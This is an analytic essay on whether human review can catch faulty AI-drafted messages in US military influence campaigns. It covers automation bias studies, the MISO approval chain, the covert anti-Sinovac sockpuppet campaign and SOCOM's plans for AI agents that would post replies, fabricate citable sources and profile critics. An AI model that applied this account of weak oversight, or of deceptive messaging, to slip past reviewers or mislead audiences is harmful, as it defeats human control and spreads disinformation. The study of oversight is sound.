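# Human review of machine recommendations in military influence campaigns

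## Influence campaigns, machine recommendations and how people misjudge them

A military influence campaign is a planned series of messages meant to change what a chosen audience believes or does. The audience may be enemy soldiers, civilians near the fighting, a neutral government or the population of an allied country. The messages may be sent by leaflet, loudspeaker, radio, text message or social media. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose audiences, draft messages and recommend what to send, and they say that a person reviews and approves the output. How much reassurance this review offers depends on whether the officer compares a draft with evidence from elsewhere or just reads it, finds it plausible and signs.

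The US military calls its influence campaigns military information support operations (MISO). The official name changed in 2010, but the older term, psychological operations (PSYOP), is still in use (Congressional Research Service, 2018). *Military Information Support Operations*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 doctrine manual, defines MISO as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately their behaviour. By this definition, a leaflet fails if soldiers admire it but don't act on it.

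People have often run influence campaigns badly without any machine involved. *Psychological Operations Test Military Aptitude*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that a 2004 Army evaluation found PSYOP in Afghanistan and Iraq had achieved much less than expected, and that practitioners have often lacked a clear grasp of their audience's values or a credible message. A fair test of machine advice would compare it with the work of staffs like these rather than with perfect work.

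### A leaflet for a garrison

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends an option that a person may accept or reject. In an influence campaign, the system may include a large language model, which is an AI system trained on text to write and analyse text on request. The system can advise on the audience, theme, wording and timing of messages, and on their effect once they are sent.

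In a hypothetical case, four hundred soldiers, mostly conscripts, hold a river town, and the opposing commander wants them to surrender before he has to assault it. His psychological operations team has software that processes prisoner interviews, intercepted messages and local news. The software recommends a leaflet.

The machine first recommends that the leaflet address conscripts from one province. The reviewer has to find out whether those conscripts are really in the town or only on an old roster, and whether they could do what the leaflet urges. A conscript who wants to surrender may be unable to get past his own sergeants. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to examine both how open an audience is to influence and how able it is to bring about the desired result. Soldier Systems Daily, in a notice of the Army's manual on audience analysis, describes the analysis as an input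 to the planning, development, delivery and assessment of messages. A mistake in the analysis can therefore affect all of these stages. A reviewer who sees only the finished leaflet may not notice that a well-written message is addressed to the wrong people.

The theme is that the garrison's commander has abandoned his men, and somebody must check whether this is true. If the claim rests on a relief column turning back, somebody must confirm that it did. The theme must also fit the aim of the commander running the campaign. If he hopes to negotiate with the garrison's commander next week, a leaflet calling that officer a coward would make the negotiation harder.

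The leaflet's wording and picture need more checks. The draft may use a verb for "give yourselves up" that local people associate with criminals and the police. A reviewer who does not read the language can ask the software to translate the draft back into English, but software that chose the wrong verb may well turn it back into the right English one, which would hide the mistake. The picture may show a local saint in a way that believers find insulting; the Joint Chiefs of Staff list taboos, venerated figures and myths among the things that planners need to know. The law of war forbids threatening that there will be no survivors, so the leaflet must not say that nobody who stays will be spared. It can promise safe passage only if the troops at the crossing point have orders to keep that promise.

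The software recommends dropping the leaflets on Thursday night, after the garrison's rations have run short. The reviewer has to know whether the crossing will be free of artillery fire, whether anyone will be there to receive prisoners, and whether the drop gives away the date of the assault. Thirty soldiers cross the river in the following week, and the software attributes this to the leaflet and recommends a second one. The reviewer must ask what else happened that week that could have led them to cross.

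Hardly anyone could make all these checks alone. They call for a linguist, a lawyer, an intelligence analyst and someone who knows the commander's plan, which is one reason the US approval process passes messages through several staff offices. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI, considers it rare for a machine's user to have enough expertise to audit its output. Some advocates would give the cultural judgement to the machine too. A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal describes proposals for AI with enough historical and cultural context to identify why a narrative moves a given population. The article presents this as an ambition and gives no evidence that such a system works. If the reviewer asks that system whether its own picture of the saint will offend, he gets a second recommendation from the same source. To verify the first one independently,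 he would need to check it against evidence that the machine did not supply.

### Human in the loop

With a human "in the loop", a machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. An officer must sign off on the leaflet, for example, before it goes to the printer. Under supervision, which US weapons policy calls a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes such operators as able to monitor and halt a weapon's attack on a target. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts without further human intervention. Software that posts surrender appeals on social media could run in any of these three ways.

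Approval and supervision differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. If he is asleep, busy or unsure, the message goes out under supervision but not under approval. Both arrangements still depend on him noticing what is wrong.

US policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not mean a human must be in the loop. A person may decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The policy covers weapons, not influence materials such as leaflets, and its wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days.

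Even a true approval step does not guarantee safety. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk and can create "a false sense of security". She adds that human control is sometimes the worse option. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. A reviewer can therefore do harm by interfering as well as by approving recommendations without scrutiny.

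### The cockpit research

The idea that people lean too heavily on automated advice took shape in aviation research of the 1990s. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani reported on a flight simulation in which pilots used checklists to deal with an engine problem. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx write in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. The cockpit indicators contradicted the automated advice.

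Over the following years Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues named the phenomenon automation bias. Their paper *Automation Bias* (1998) defined it as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".Essentially, people rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. This leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer commits an error of commission if he approves the insulting verb that the software recommends. If the software also screens drafts for offensive images but does not flag the picture of the saint, and he passes it for that reason, he commits an error of omission.

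*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

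Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet they underrated the aid, guessing that it gave correct directions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People's stated trust in a machine is thus a poor guide to how they will use it. Aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

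Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, also make these mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that both experts and novices become complacent, paying less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it. Simple practice did not eliminate the problem. The 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, which tested trained pilots in airline-type cockpits, has two results relevant to any system of sign-offs. Making pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who said that they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots explaining their decisions also tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never been there, which suggests that a reviewer's sincere statement that he checked is weak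 evidence that he did.

Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the person's reach. They call the bias weak when the person does not look at that evidence, and strong when he looks and follows the machine anyway. They do not count an error as automation bias if there was no such evidence, or if an unreasonable workload left no time to use it. An officer who approves a mistranslated message in a language he cannot read, with no linguist to ask, is therefore not necessarily biased. His superiors have given him a check he could not perform, and training him to be more sceptical would not help.

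### Four outcomes

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, is rejecting a machine's advice even though its record warrants following it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested West Point cadets and members of the public on aircraft identification and sorted each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
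|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (error of commission) | Correct rejection |

The table leaves out errors of omission because it covers only cases where the machine gave advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure such errors. The labels also describe outcomes, not motives. Someone who rejects good advice may distrust the machine or may be confident in his own answer. Researchers therefore often record what a person thought before the advice arrived. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the person was right at first and switched to a wrong answer. A message reviewer usually has no first answer to record because he sees the machine's draft before thinking of one himself, so nobody can tell whether the draft changed his mind.

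Calibrated trust means relying on advice in proportion to how often it is right, but this doesn't ensure that a reviewer stops faulty advice. If 90 of 100 drafts are sound and a reviewer approves 90 at random, his reliance matches the machine's record exactly, yet on average nine of the ten faulty drafts go out. He also needs the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats as the core of appropriate reliance. The figure to ask for is the catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops.

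Overall scores can hide a drop in how often people catch wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was right in 75% of trials. When participants saw only an overall recommendation, they followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. When the researchers added explanations and separate advice for each type of input, participants followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The added information made them more willing to agree but no better at recognizing when the advice was wrong. The share of good decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right.

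### Why a message is harder to check than a target

Using the table requires knowing whether the advice was right. An aircraft or vehicle is either hostile or not at the moment of decision, even if the operator cannot tell which. Another sensor might reveal the answer, and wreckage may reveal it later. Kahn and colleagues could measure automation bias because they knew what each aircraft was. They limited that analysis to the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against visible features.

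Some parts of the leaflet can be checked against facts, such as whether the relief column turned back and what the verb means. But no fact makes one leaflet the correct one. Twenty different drafts might work, and competent specialists would rank them differently. Researchers who study language models have met the same difficulty, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes advice as desirable or undesirable as well as correct or incorrect. That keeps the table usable, but each entry then depends on who does the judging.

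Feedback is also a problem, because it is hard to tell whether a message caused what followed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count increased surrenders among the signs of success, but warn that competing messages, spontaneous events and other uncontrollable factors also affect what an audience does. In one of their own success stories, from 2012, a small US team helped produce five radio messages in Guatemala telling people on the coast that the two governments were working together against smugglers. The Joint Chiefs credit the broadcasts with effects within weeks, including a shift in smuggling patterns. But the broadcasts supported a military and law enforcement operation that was intercepting boats, cash and cocaine, which alone could have made smugglers change their routes. Failure is just as hard to interpret. If nobody leaves the river town, the leaflet may have been poor, or the garrison's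 officers may have threatened to shoot anyone who tried.

A reviewer who never learns which of his approvals were mistakes has no record for judging how much to trust the machine. The best substitute is to test the draft beforehand on people who resemble the audience, a step the Joint Chiefs of Staff include in message design. Prisoners from the same province could immediately say what is wrong with the verb. But such testing takes time, and machine drafting is attractive in large part because it is fast.

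Messages are easier to review than targets in some ways. An officer can hold a leaflet for an hour so that a linguist can check it, while an air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide. The officer can also correct a sentence before the leaflet goes out. These advantages help mostly with reviewing the factual parts of a message.

Other parts are value judgements. Should the leaflet frighten conscripts by mentioning their families? Is it acceptable to urge surrender if the enemy punishes the relatives of those who give up? Should the United States put its name to the message at once, later or never? Facts bear on all of these questions, and a machine may forecast which version would lead more men to surrender, but it has no record of accuracy in judging whether the extra surrenders justify the threat. That choice belongs to the approval authority, the commander or official who must approve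 the message before it goes out.

Automation bias in the strict sense applies only to the factual parts of a recommendation, because it compares reliance with accuracy. On questions of value, the danger is that nobody makes the choice. An officer who approves the frightening version of a message because the software ranked it first may have every fact right and still not have decided whether to frighten anyone. His signature will look the same as that of an officer who considered the question and said yes.

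## How the US military approves messages: the process and two covert campaigns

Before a US officer signs the surrender leaflet, other officials have already decided which audiences the command may address, which themes it may use and how openly the United States will admit to being the source. Because the officer works within these limits, he can read the leaflet carefully and still miss a bad decision about them.

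Outsiders can follow the process only in outline, because the governing instruction, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), is a controlled document that the department does not post publicly. The 2014 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff is public and describes the main steps and who decides at each. In the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), the secretary ordered the department to replace the term MISO with the older term PSYOP and told his policy staff to revise the instruction to match. The two terms have the same meaning, and the order did not change who approves what.

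### From programme to printed leaflet

Work on a campaign starts with a programme, a basic plan that lists the objectives, the possible audiences, the themes to stress and to avoid, the media, the funding and the people who may approve individual products. A combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region such as the Pacific, sends the programme through the Joint Staff to civilian policy officials in the Pentagon. They consult other departments, including the State Department, before anyone approves it. Even with an approved programme, the commander needs a separate execute order to send any messages.

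Specialists then analyse the audiences the programme permits, drawing largely on intelligence the commander's forces collect, and update the analysis throughout the campaign. They use it to design a series, a set of messages and actions aimed at one audience for one objective. In the river town, a leaflet, a loudspeaker broadcast and a radio message for the conscripts could make up one series, while appeals to their officers would need another. Reviewers consider whether the series suits its purpose, whether its arguments are accurate, whether the unit can afford it, how long it will run and how likely it is to influence the audience. Designers then draft the individual products and test whether people understand and accept the argument.

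Formal approval comes next. Officers and sergeants from the psychological operations unit review the series, and their commander is the first who can approve or stop it. It then passes through the staff sections of each higher headquarters, with an officer at every level responsible for keeping it moving, until it reaches whoever holds final authority. Nobody may start printing before final approval. A military lawyer advises the commander on copyright, broadcasting rules, agreements with the host country and the ban on perfidy, which means exploiting an enemy's trust in the protections of the law of war. For example, it would be perfidy to promise the conscripts safe passage in a leaflet in order to shoot them at the crossing.

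The Joint Chiefs list two things for reviewers to judge at this step: whether the series is likely to achieve its objective, and whether its messages and media fit together. They do not list harm to the people who receive the message. The Joint Chiefs do raise unintended consequences, but at the planning stage, long before reviewers see a finished leaflet.

After releasing the messages, the unit assesses their effect and adjusts the series. The US task force in Afghanistan had a detachment for this, with social scientists, media analysts, cultural advisers and a specialist in operations research. They combined opinion surveys, focus groups and intelligence about the insurgents. Most units would struggle to assemble a team like that. The work also took place over a long period, so the task force could use the findings to improve later messages but could not recall those already sent.

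### Who can say yes

The secretary of defense normally approves a programme that forms part of a regional or war plan. The under secretary for policy approves peacetime programmes and those outside any plan. Neither has to review every product, and the secretary can use the execute order to delegate approval of series and products to the combatant commander. The combatant commander passes that authority down to the lowest practical level, which may be the commander of a combat unit in the field. That commander and his staff then review the material. In Afghanistan, the task force took its products to the deputy chief of staff of US forces there.

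Diplomats also have a say, and the rules in force determine how much. In peacetime, the ambassador supervises the work of US agencies in the country and may restrict military influence campaigns there. The programme or the wider plan specifies when the military needs the ambassador's agreement. Each combatant command also has a group that coordinates with civilian agencies and can comment on a plan but cannot veto it.

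US law also requires the president to issue a formal finding to authorize covert action, meaning activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. However, the law exempts traditional military activities, and an approved programme may allow the military to delay admitting that it sent a message, or never to admit it. The Joint Chiefs note that their standing instruction does not authorize covert MISO. Whether a secret campaign needs a presidential finding therefore depends on how officials classify it, and a reviewer could not work out the classification from the text of a draft post.

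MISO by definition addresses foreigners, and the military may not target Americans with propaganda. MISO soldiers may hand out safety information after a hurricane in the United States, but in that case a civilian agency supplies the themes and approves every product, and the military does not count the work as MISO. These rules restrict only whom the military targets, so Americans may still read public posts written for foreigners.

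### The campaign against China's vaccine

According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the US military began a secret effort in spring 2020 to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid. Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos on social media and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and, above all, China's Sinovac vaccine, which would be the first available in the Philippines. Reporters found at least 300 of the fake accounts on X, almost all created in summer 2020. One post in Tagalog called China's protective equipment, masks and vaccine "FAKE".

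US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version of the campaign for Muslims. Its posts focused on the claim that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said it used no pig products, and many Islamic authorities held that a vaccine with gelatin would still be permissible because it saved lives. One image showed a Chinese flag as a curtain, with women in hijabs on one side and pigs stuck with syringes on the other.

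General Jonathan Braga, the special operations commander responsible for Southeast Asia, pressed his superiors in Washington to let him respond to Beijing, which was spreading a false story that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan. Reuters does not name the official who approved the campaign, but it reports that a secret 2019 order by the secretary of defense, Mark Esper, made it possible. The order raised competition with China and Russia to the priority of active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department when they ran psychological operations against either country. Congress explicitly authorized clandestine influence operations outside war zones the same year. Before then, the military had needed embassy approval for such operations in peacetime, according to three former Pentagon officials.

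At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing in video calls with the Pentagon that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. One former diplomat recalled warning that relations with Manila were too fragile to risk. Their opposition might have ended the campaign under the old rules, but Esper's order allowed the Pentagon to overrule them, and it did. A senior officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

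The diplomats knew the region, caught the fault early, and described the danger plainly, as a human reviewer should. But they no longer had a veto, so their objection, though accurate, did not stop the posts and added nothing to the catch rate.

The people who could have stopped the campaign were judging it against a different goal. If the aim is to make Muslims distrust China, a post about pork gelatin looks like a good one, and a reviewer who asks only whether it will achieve that aim has every reason to approve it. Automation bias played no part in the approval, because the officers wanted the effect the posts were having. But the campaign also made factual claims that a reviewer could have checked, such as the claim that the vaccine was fake. In July 2020 the vaccine was still in trials, and nobody had grounds for saying that. Reuters does not report whether anyone in the approval chain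 asked for evidence.

Later warnings also had little effect. Facebook's staff easily identified the false accounts, and in summer 2020 the company's executives told the Pentagon that the military was breaking Facebook's rules and spreading misinformation about Covid. The Pentagon promised to stop the Covid material but did not. Facebook complained to President Biden's National Security Council soon after he took office, and by spring 2021 the council had ordered the military to end all anti-vaccine messages. Some posts continued through April, and other deceptive Covid messages appeared into the summer, for reasons Reuters could not establish. With a human in the loop, messages should not continue after the White House has withdrawn its consent.

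### What the campaign did

Nobody has measured the campaign's effect on vaccination. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that the impact was impossible to measure, though he thought distrust of the vaccine was "incredibly harmful" at a time when Filipinos could not get any other.

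The vaccination figures are at most weak evidence that the campaign reduced vaccination. In June 2021, when the accounts had been active for about a year, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million. President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused the vaccine. But many Filipinos distrusted vaccines after the 2016 rollout of a dengue vaccine, and distrusted anything Chinese because of China's conduct in the South China Sea. Sinovac had also been available for only three months. To separate the campaign's effect from these other causes, a researcher would need to know at least who had seen the posts.

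Reuters reports no sign that the campaign's posts weakened Beijing's influence in Manila, which was the reason for running them. The posts were meant to make people vaguely distrustful of China and didn't ask for any action that could be counted. The Joint Chiefs give an example from Peru in which the effect was easier to measure. US and Peruvian forces advertised rewards for information about terrorist crimes, and several of the informants who collected a payment said that the radio and print messages had prompted them to call. They may have said this to please the people paying them, but the messages asked for phone calls, which the police could count.

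### The Central Command accounts

Part of this activity became public in 2022, two years before the vaccine story, when researchers at Stanford University published a report describing a set of social media accounts as pro-Western bots. The Pentagon had begun examining some of the same accounts in an internal review in late 2021. The Washington Post then revealed that review and reported that the military had used fake accounts to answer China's claim that Covid came from the United States. The anti-vaccine messages stayed secret until Reuters uncovered them.

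In an internal investigation, X used network addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 false accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa. Former officers told Reuters that senior Central Command officers had launched the vaccine messages there. The accounts also carried other material, and it is unclear who approved it. When Facebook first objected, the military replied that many of its accounts were used for counterterrorism and asked the company to leave them up. Some of the false accounts that Reuters examined had been active for more than five years.

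The Pentagon's own review found social and political messages that this defence does not fit. A senior defense official described them as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective, but would not give examples. If he is right, approving them was a worse failure than approving the vaccine campaign. An officer may believe, however wrongly, that discrediting China matters more than vaccinating Filipinos, but a message with no acceptable objective should fail the most basic check in the process, because every series is supposed to serve one objective from an approved programme.

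Either somebody approved those messages without making the check, or the messages went out without proper approval. The second explanation is easy to believe because the review also found that military leaders had not kept enough control over their contractors, but the public evidence does not show which happened. Reuters also does not report any measure of what the Central Command accounts achieved.

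Most of the detection came from outside the military. Facebook's staff, X's investigators and the Stanford researchers all found the accounts without access to any approval file. The main contractor, General Dynamics IT, made the accounts easier to find by doing too little to hide where they came from, which the Pentagon's auditors criticized as "sloppy tradecraft". If a contractor corrects that fault, the next campaign will be harder to find, whether or not anyone has reviewed its messages properly.

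After the review, the Pentagon withdrew the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors. Commanders must now work closely with US diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the rules restrict "broad population messaging" of the kind used against the vaccine. Because the campaigns are secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell how well these changes work. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

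These two episodes are not enough to estimate how often review fails. They shared accounts, contractors and a headquarters town, so they are not fully independent. Campaigns that reviewers stopped seldom reach the newspapers, and there may have been many. Much of what Reuters learned also came from unnamed former officials, some of whom had lost the argument at the time. However, the Pentagon has admitted the central fact, which is enough to show that human approval was not a reliable safeguard even when people rather than language models wrote the messages. A record for machine-drafted messages would have to be better than this one to count as good.

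### The complaint that approval takes too long

Many practitioners see the opposite danger, that approval takes too long. Colonel John Wilcox, a US Army civil affairs officer, makes their case in *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The article opens with an operator who has a truthful exposé ready to publish but has waited more than seventy-two hours for permission. Meanwhile, a fake video of an allied commander committing a war crime has drawn three million views. The request is with lawyers whose review procedure was designed for strikes, and riots will have begun by the time they approve it.

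The scene is an illustration. The article also claims that adversaries act in minutes while the United States takes weeks or months, but it gives no measured approval times. Former officials told Reuters that embassy approval had often hampered commanders trying to answer Beijing quickly, but they gave no figures either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call an "uncomplicated, rapid product approval process" crucial and tell commanders to cut unnecessary staff work, though they set no time limit when describing the approval step. The complaint that approval is slow is plausible and comes from people who have done the job, but it is still unclear how long a typical message waits.

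Approval time probably varies a great deal from one message to another. A leaflet that fits an existing programme may need only a nearby commander's signature. A new theme or audience may have to go back to Washington, where several departments will want to comment. The Joint Chiefs keep some programmes approved in advance for emergencies such as evacuations and disaster relief, which should shorten the wait. Finding the delays would require a record of when each series entered and left each office. US Special Operations Command hopes machines will speed up drafting, but faster drafting would not help a message already waiting for approval and could easily make the queue longer.

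Some of the delay seems to protect nobody. Wilcox complains of "phantom doctrine", requirements that staff officers impose because they appear in an old manual, although no policy requires them. Dropping these would do little harm. His larger proposal is that practitioners act freely within limits set beforehand instead of asking permission for each action, and that commanders treat doing nothing as a greater risk than sending an imperfect message. He also advises practitioners to look for someone who already holds the necessary authority instead of requesting it themselves, and to rely on contractors and influencers for speed and reach.

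The vaccine campaign shows risks in parts of this programme. Esper's order removed an approval step that had slowed commanders down, so commanders could ignore six officials who had a sound objection. The contractors extended the campaign's reach, but the military lost control of them. Limits set beforehand can still be useful. A standing ban on false claims about medicine would have blocked the post about fake vaccines without delaying truthful messages. But someone has to foresee a harm to write a rule against it, and in 2019 hardly anyone in the Pentagon was likely to be thinking about vaccines. The restriction on messages to broad populations came only after the damage was done.

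Some messages are also less urgent than the complaint implies. A reply to a fake video that has set off a riot may be useless by the next morning, but the campaign against Sinovac went on for about a year, and its first posts appeared months before the vaccine did. The military would have lost very little by waiting a few weeks for an answer from the embassy in Manila, which would very likely have said no.

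## US Special Operations Command's plans for machine-written messages

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the military's special operations forces, has asked industry for software that would reply to online posts while people are still arguing about them. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, published in August 2025, SOCOM officials wrote in a procurement document that the online world moves too fast for service members to engage an audience properly. They hoped a purpose-built program could help them "influence audiences in real time". Dan Lessard, the command's spokesman, told The Intercept that Pentagon rules for AI require "human oversight and decision-making". His statement leaves open whether a person would read each message before it went out.

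### The wish list

The document lists technology that SOCOM hopes to buy within five to seven years, so it is poor evidence of what the command already has. It is probably a version of SOCOM's broad agency announcement, a standing invitation to companies and laboratories to propose research. USSOCOM's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) is an earlier version, and DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reports that the command added "agentic AI" in mid-2025.

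An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task with little human instruction. SOCOM wants a team of them, each with its own role, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would scan online discussion, analyse the situation and reply with messages that serve MISO objectives. They should also be able to "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material for friendly messages to cite. Planners would test a campaign beforehand on agents that imitate particular individuals and groups, and SOCOM would also like to test campaigns on models of entire societies.

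Suppose the commander outside the river town had such a system. A resident posts on a local forum that guards at the crossing beat soldiers who surrender. One agent finds the post, and another predicts that it will discourage surrenders. A third drafts a denial. A fourth simulates a nineteen-year-old conscript reading the denial and reports that he would believe it. The denial could be online within moments of the resident's post.

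Nothing public shows that SOCOM has bought a system like this. By May 2025 it had general-purpose generative AI on its secure and classified networks, under a contract reported in Taylor's *Generative AI contract extended between Legion and USSOCOM for secure network operations* (2025). Aptima, a US company, has announced a small-business award from the command to develop software that tracks how online narratives change and how audiences respond to them. That software would do part of the scanning. In December 2025 SOCOM invited developers to demonstrate AI agents at a Florida air force range in April 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025), but the invitation concerned special operations equipment in general.

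### Where a person could read the message

Before the system starts, a commander could approve the audience, the objective and a list of claims that the software must never make, and then let it post by itself. That would be a real human decision, and Lessard's words would describe it accurately, but nobody would have read the denial about the beatings before the software posted it.

To put a human in the loop for each message, SOCOM would need a reviewer between the drafting agent and the forum. The command has published no estimate of how long each review would take. At a guess, someone who reads the language could compare a forty-word reply with the post it answers in a minute or two. Checking the facts in the reply could take much longer. To learn whether guards have beaten anyone, the reviewer would have to contact the unit at the crossing, and someone there would have to ask around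 and answer honestly, which could take an hour or a day. If the staff at each higher headquarters then had to review the reply, as they normally do for a series, the argument on the forum would be over long before the reply was posted.

SOCOM doesn't define "real time" in the passages that The Intercept quotes. If it means within ten minutes, a reviewer with the authority to release messages could read a reply in time, but he could seldom verify a new factual claim in it. He would also have to review every reply, and the system is meant to send many more of them. If it means within seconds, he could only supervise, and people would have read a bad reply before he stopped the system.

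The reviewer would also see only the final output of a long chain of machine work. If the analysing agent has mistaken a joke for an accusation, the denial may be polite and factually correct but still help the enemy, because it tells everyone that the army is worried about beatings. To catch this, the reviewer would have to read the original thread. The system would probably also show how well the draft did with its simulated conscripts, but that score would not count as independent verification.

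SOCOM's request for citable source material creates a worse problem. A careful reviewer who doubts a claim will check its citation. If another agent wrote the cited article, he will find the claim confirmed and may reasonably conclude that he has done his job. He could avoid this only if the system marked everything it wrote in a way that he could see and the audience could not.

Some of the messages SOCOM has in mind would take even longer to review. The command wants software that can access the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to counter or discredit its messages, and use that information to write a more persuasive message to each of them. The Stanford researchers who exposed the pro-Western accounts in 2022 would fit that description, yet Lessard said that SOCOM's online operations do not target the American public. To check that each message complied, a reviewer would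 have to work out who the critic was, and an anonymous account provides very little evidence of that.

### What Responsible AI promises

Lessard based his assurance on the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework, which grew out of ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs the programme. The office's page *Responsible AI* describes policies, tools and training that help officials assess whether AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy. A system that passes such an assessment can still write something false later. The assessment can indicate how often to expect such errors, but finding a particular error requires someone to read the output.

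The department has published a clearer rule for machine-drafted press releases than any it has published for machine-drafted MISO replies to foreigners. Under an instruction reported by ExecutiveGov, its components must plan for staff to exercise "oversight and approval" of what generative AI produces for public affairs. Public affairs staff seem to expect this. An officer quoted in the U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* says, "We have to fact check a message before we push it out". The controlled instruction on MISO may contain a similar rule, but outsiders cannot check.

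Five months after Lessard's statement, Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 gave "Responsible AI" a different emphasis (Department of War, 2026). The section under that name bans models with ideological "tuning" and calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Elsewhere, Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" the strategy is meant to remove.

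Hegseth neither repeats nor withdraws the requirement for human oversight. He orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The board could apparently waive a rule that somebody must read each message if that rule exists only as department policy, though it may never have considered doing so. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both congressional armed services committees included teams for model oversight and assessment in their 2026 defence bills. However, these provisions concern the models, which can be managed well without anyone reading their messages.

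Another of Hegseth's orders, which calls for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, affects reviewers more directly. A reviewer might learn in the spring that his software invents place names but handles dates well, and by summer be working with a different model that has different faults. If he keeps trusting it on dates, he will be relying on the old model's record. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes overall, but he still needs to know what kinds of mistakes they make.

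### What RAND recommended

The fullest public study of these tools is *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. The researchers interviewed 18 specialists from the Defense Department, private companies and government research bodies, and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence organisations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. Many of the participants would use the tools themselves. The researchers asked what these people needed and how the department should buy it, but did not test whether anyone could catch a bad message.

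RAND concludes that generative AI can improve the analysis, planning and assessment of influence campaigns, and that the department should invest in it. The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) quotes many of the proposed uses from the full report. They include cloning an enemy commander's voice to obtain a surrender, writing individually to associates of terrorist fighters to enlist their help in deradicalization, and translating hundreds of pages of technical manuals. Another proposal is a chatbot, fed with public information, that would stand in for a target audience so planners could test messages on it. RAND also says generative AI could let fewer Americans produce more content faster.

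The researchers expect AI to multiply the abilities influence staffs already have, such as writing messages and analysing audiences, rather than give them new ones. It would presumably multiply their weaknesses too, and they warn in the full report that greater scale could increase the damage from a poor decision. RAND's examples are reaching the wrong audience, working against other national objectives, harming civilians and undermining US credibility. At a minimum, the vaccine campaign, which people ran by hand, worked against other national objectives, and it risked harming civilians and undermining US credibility.

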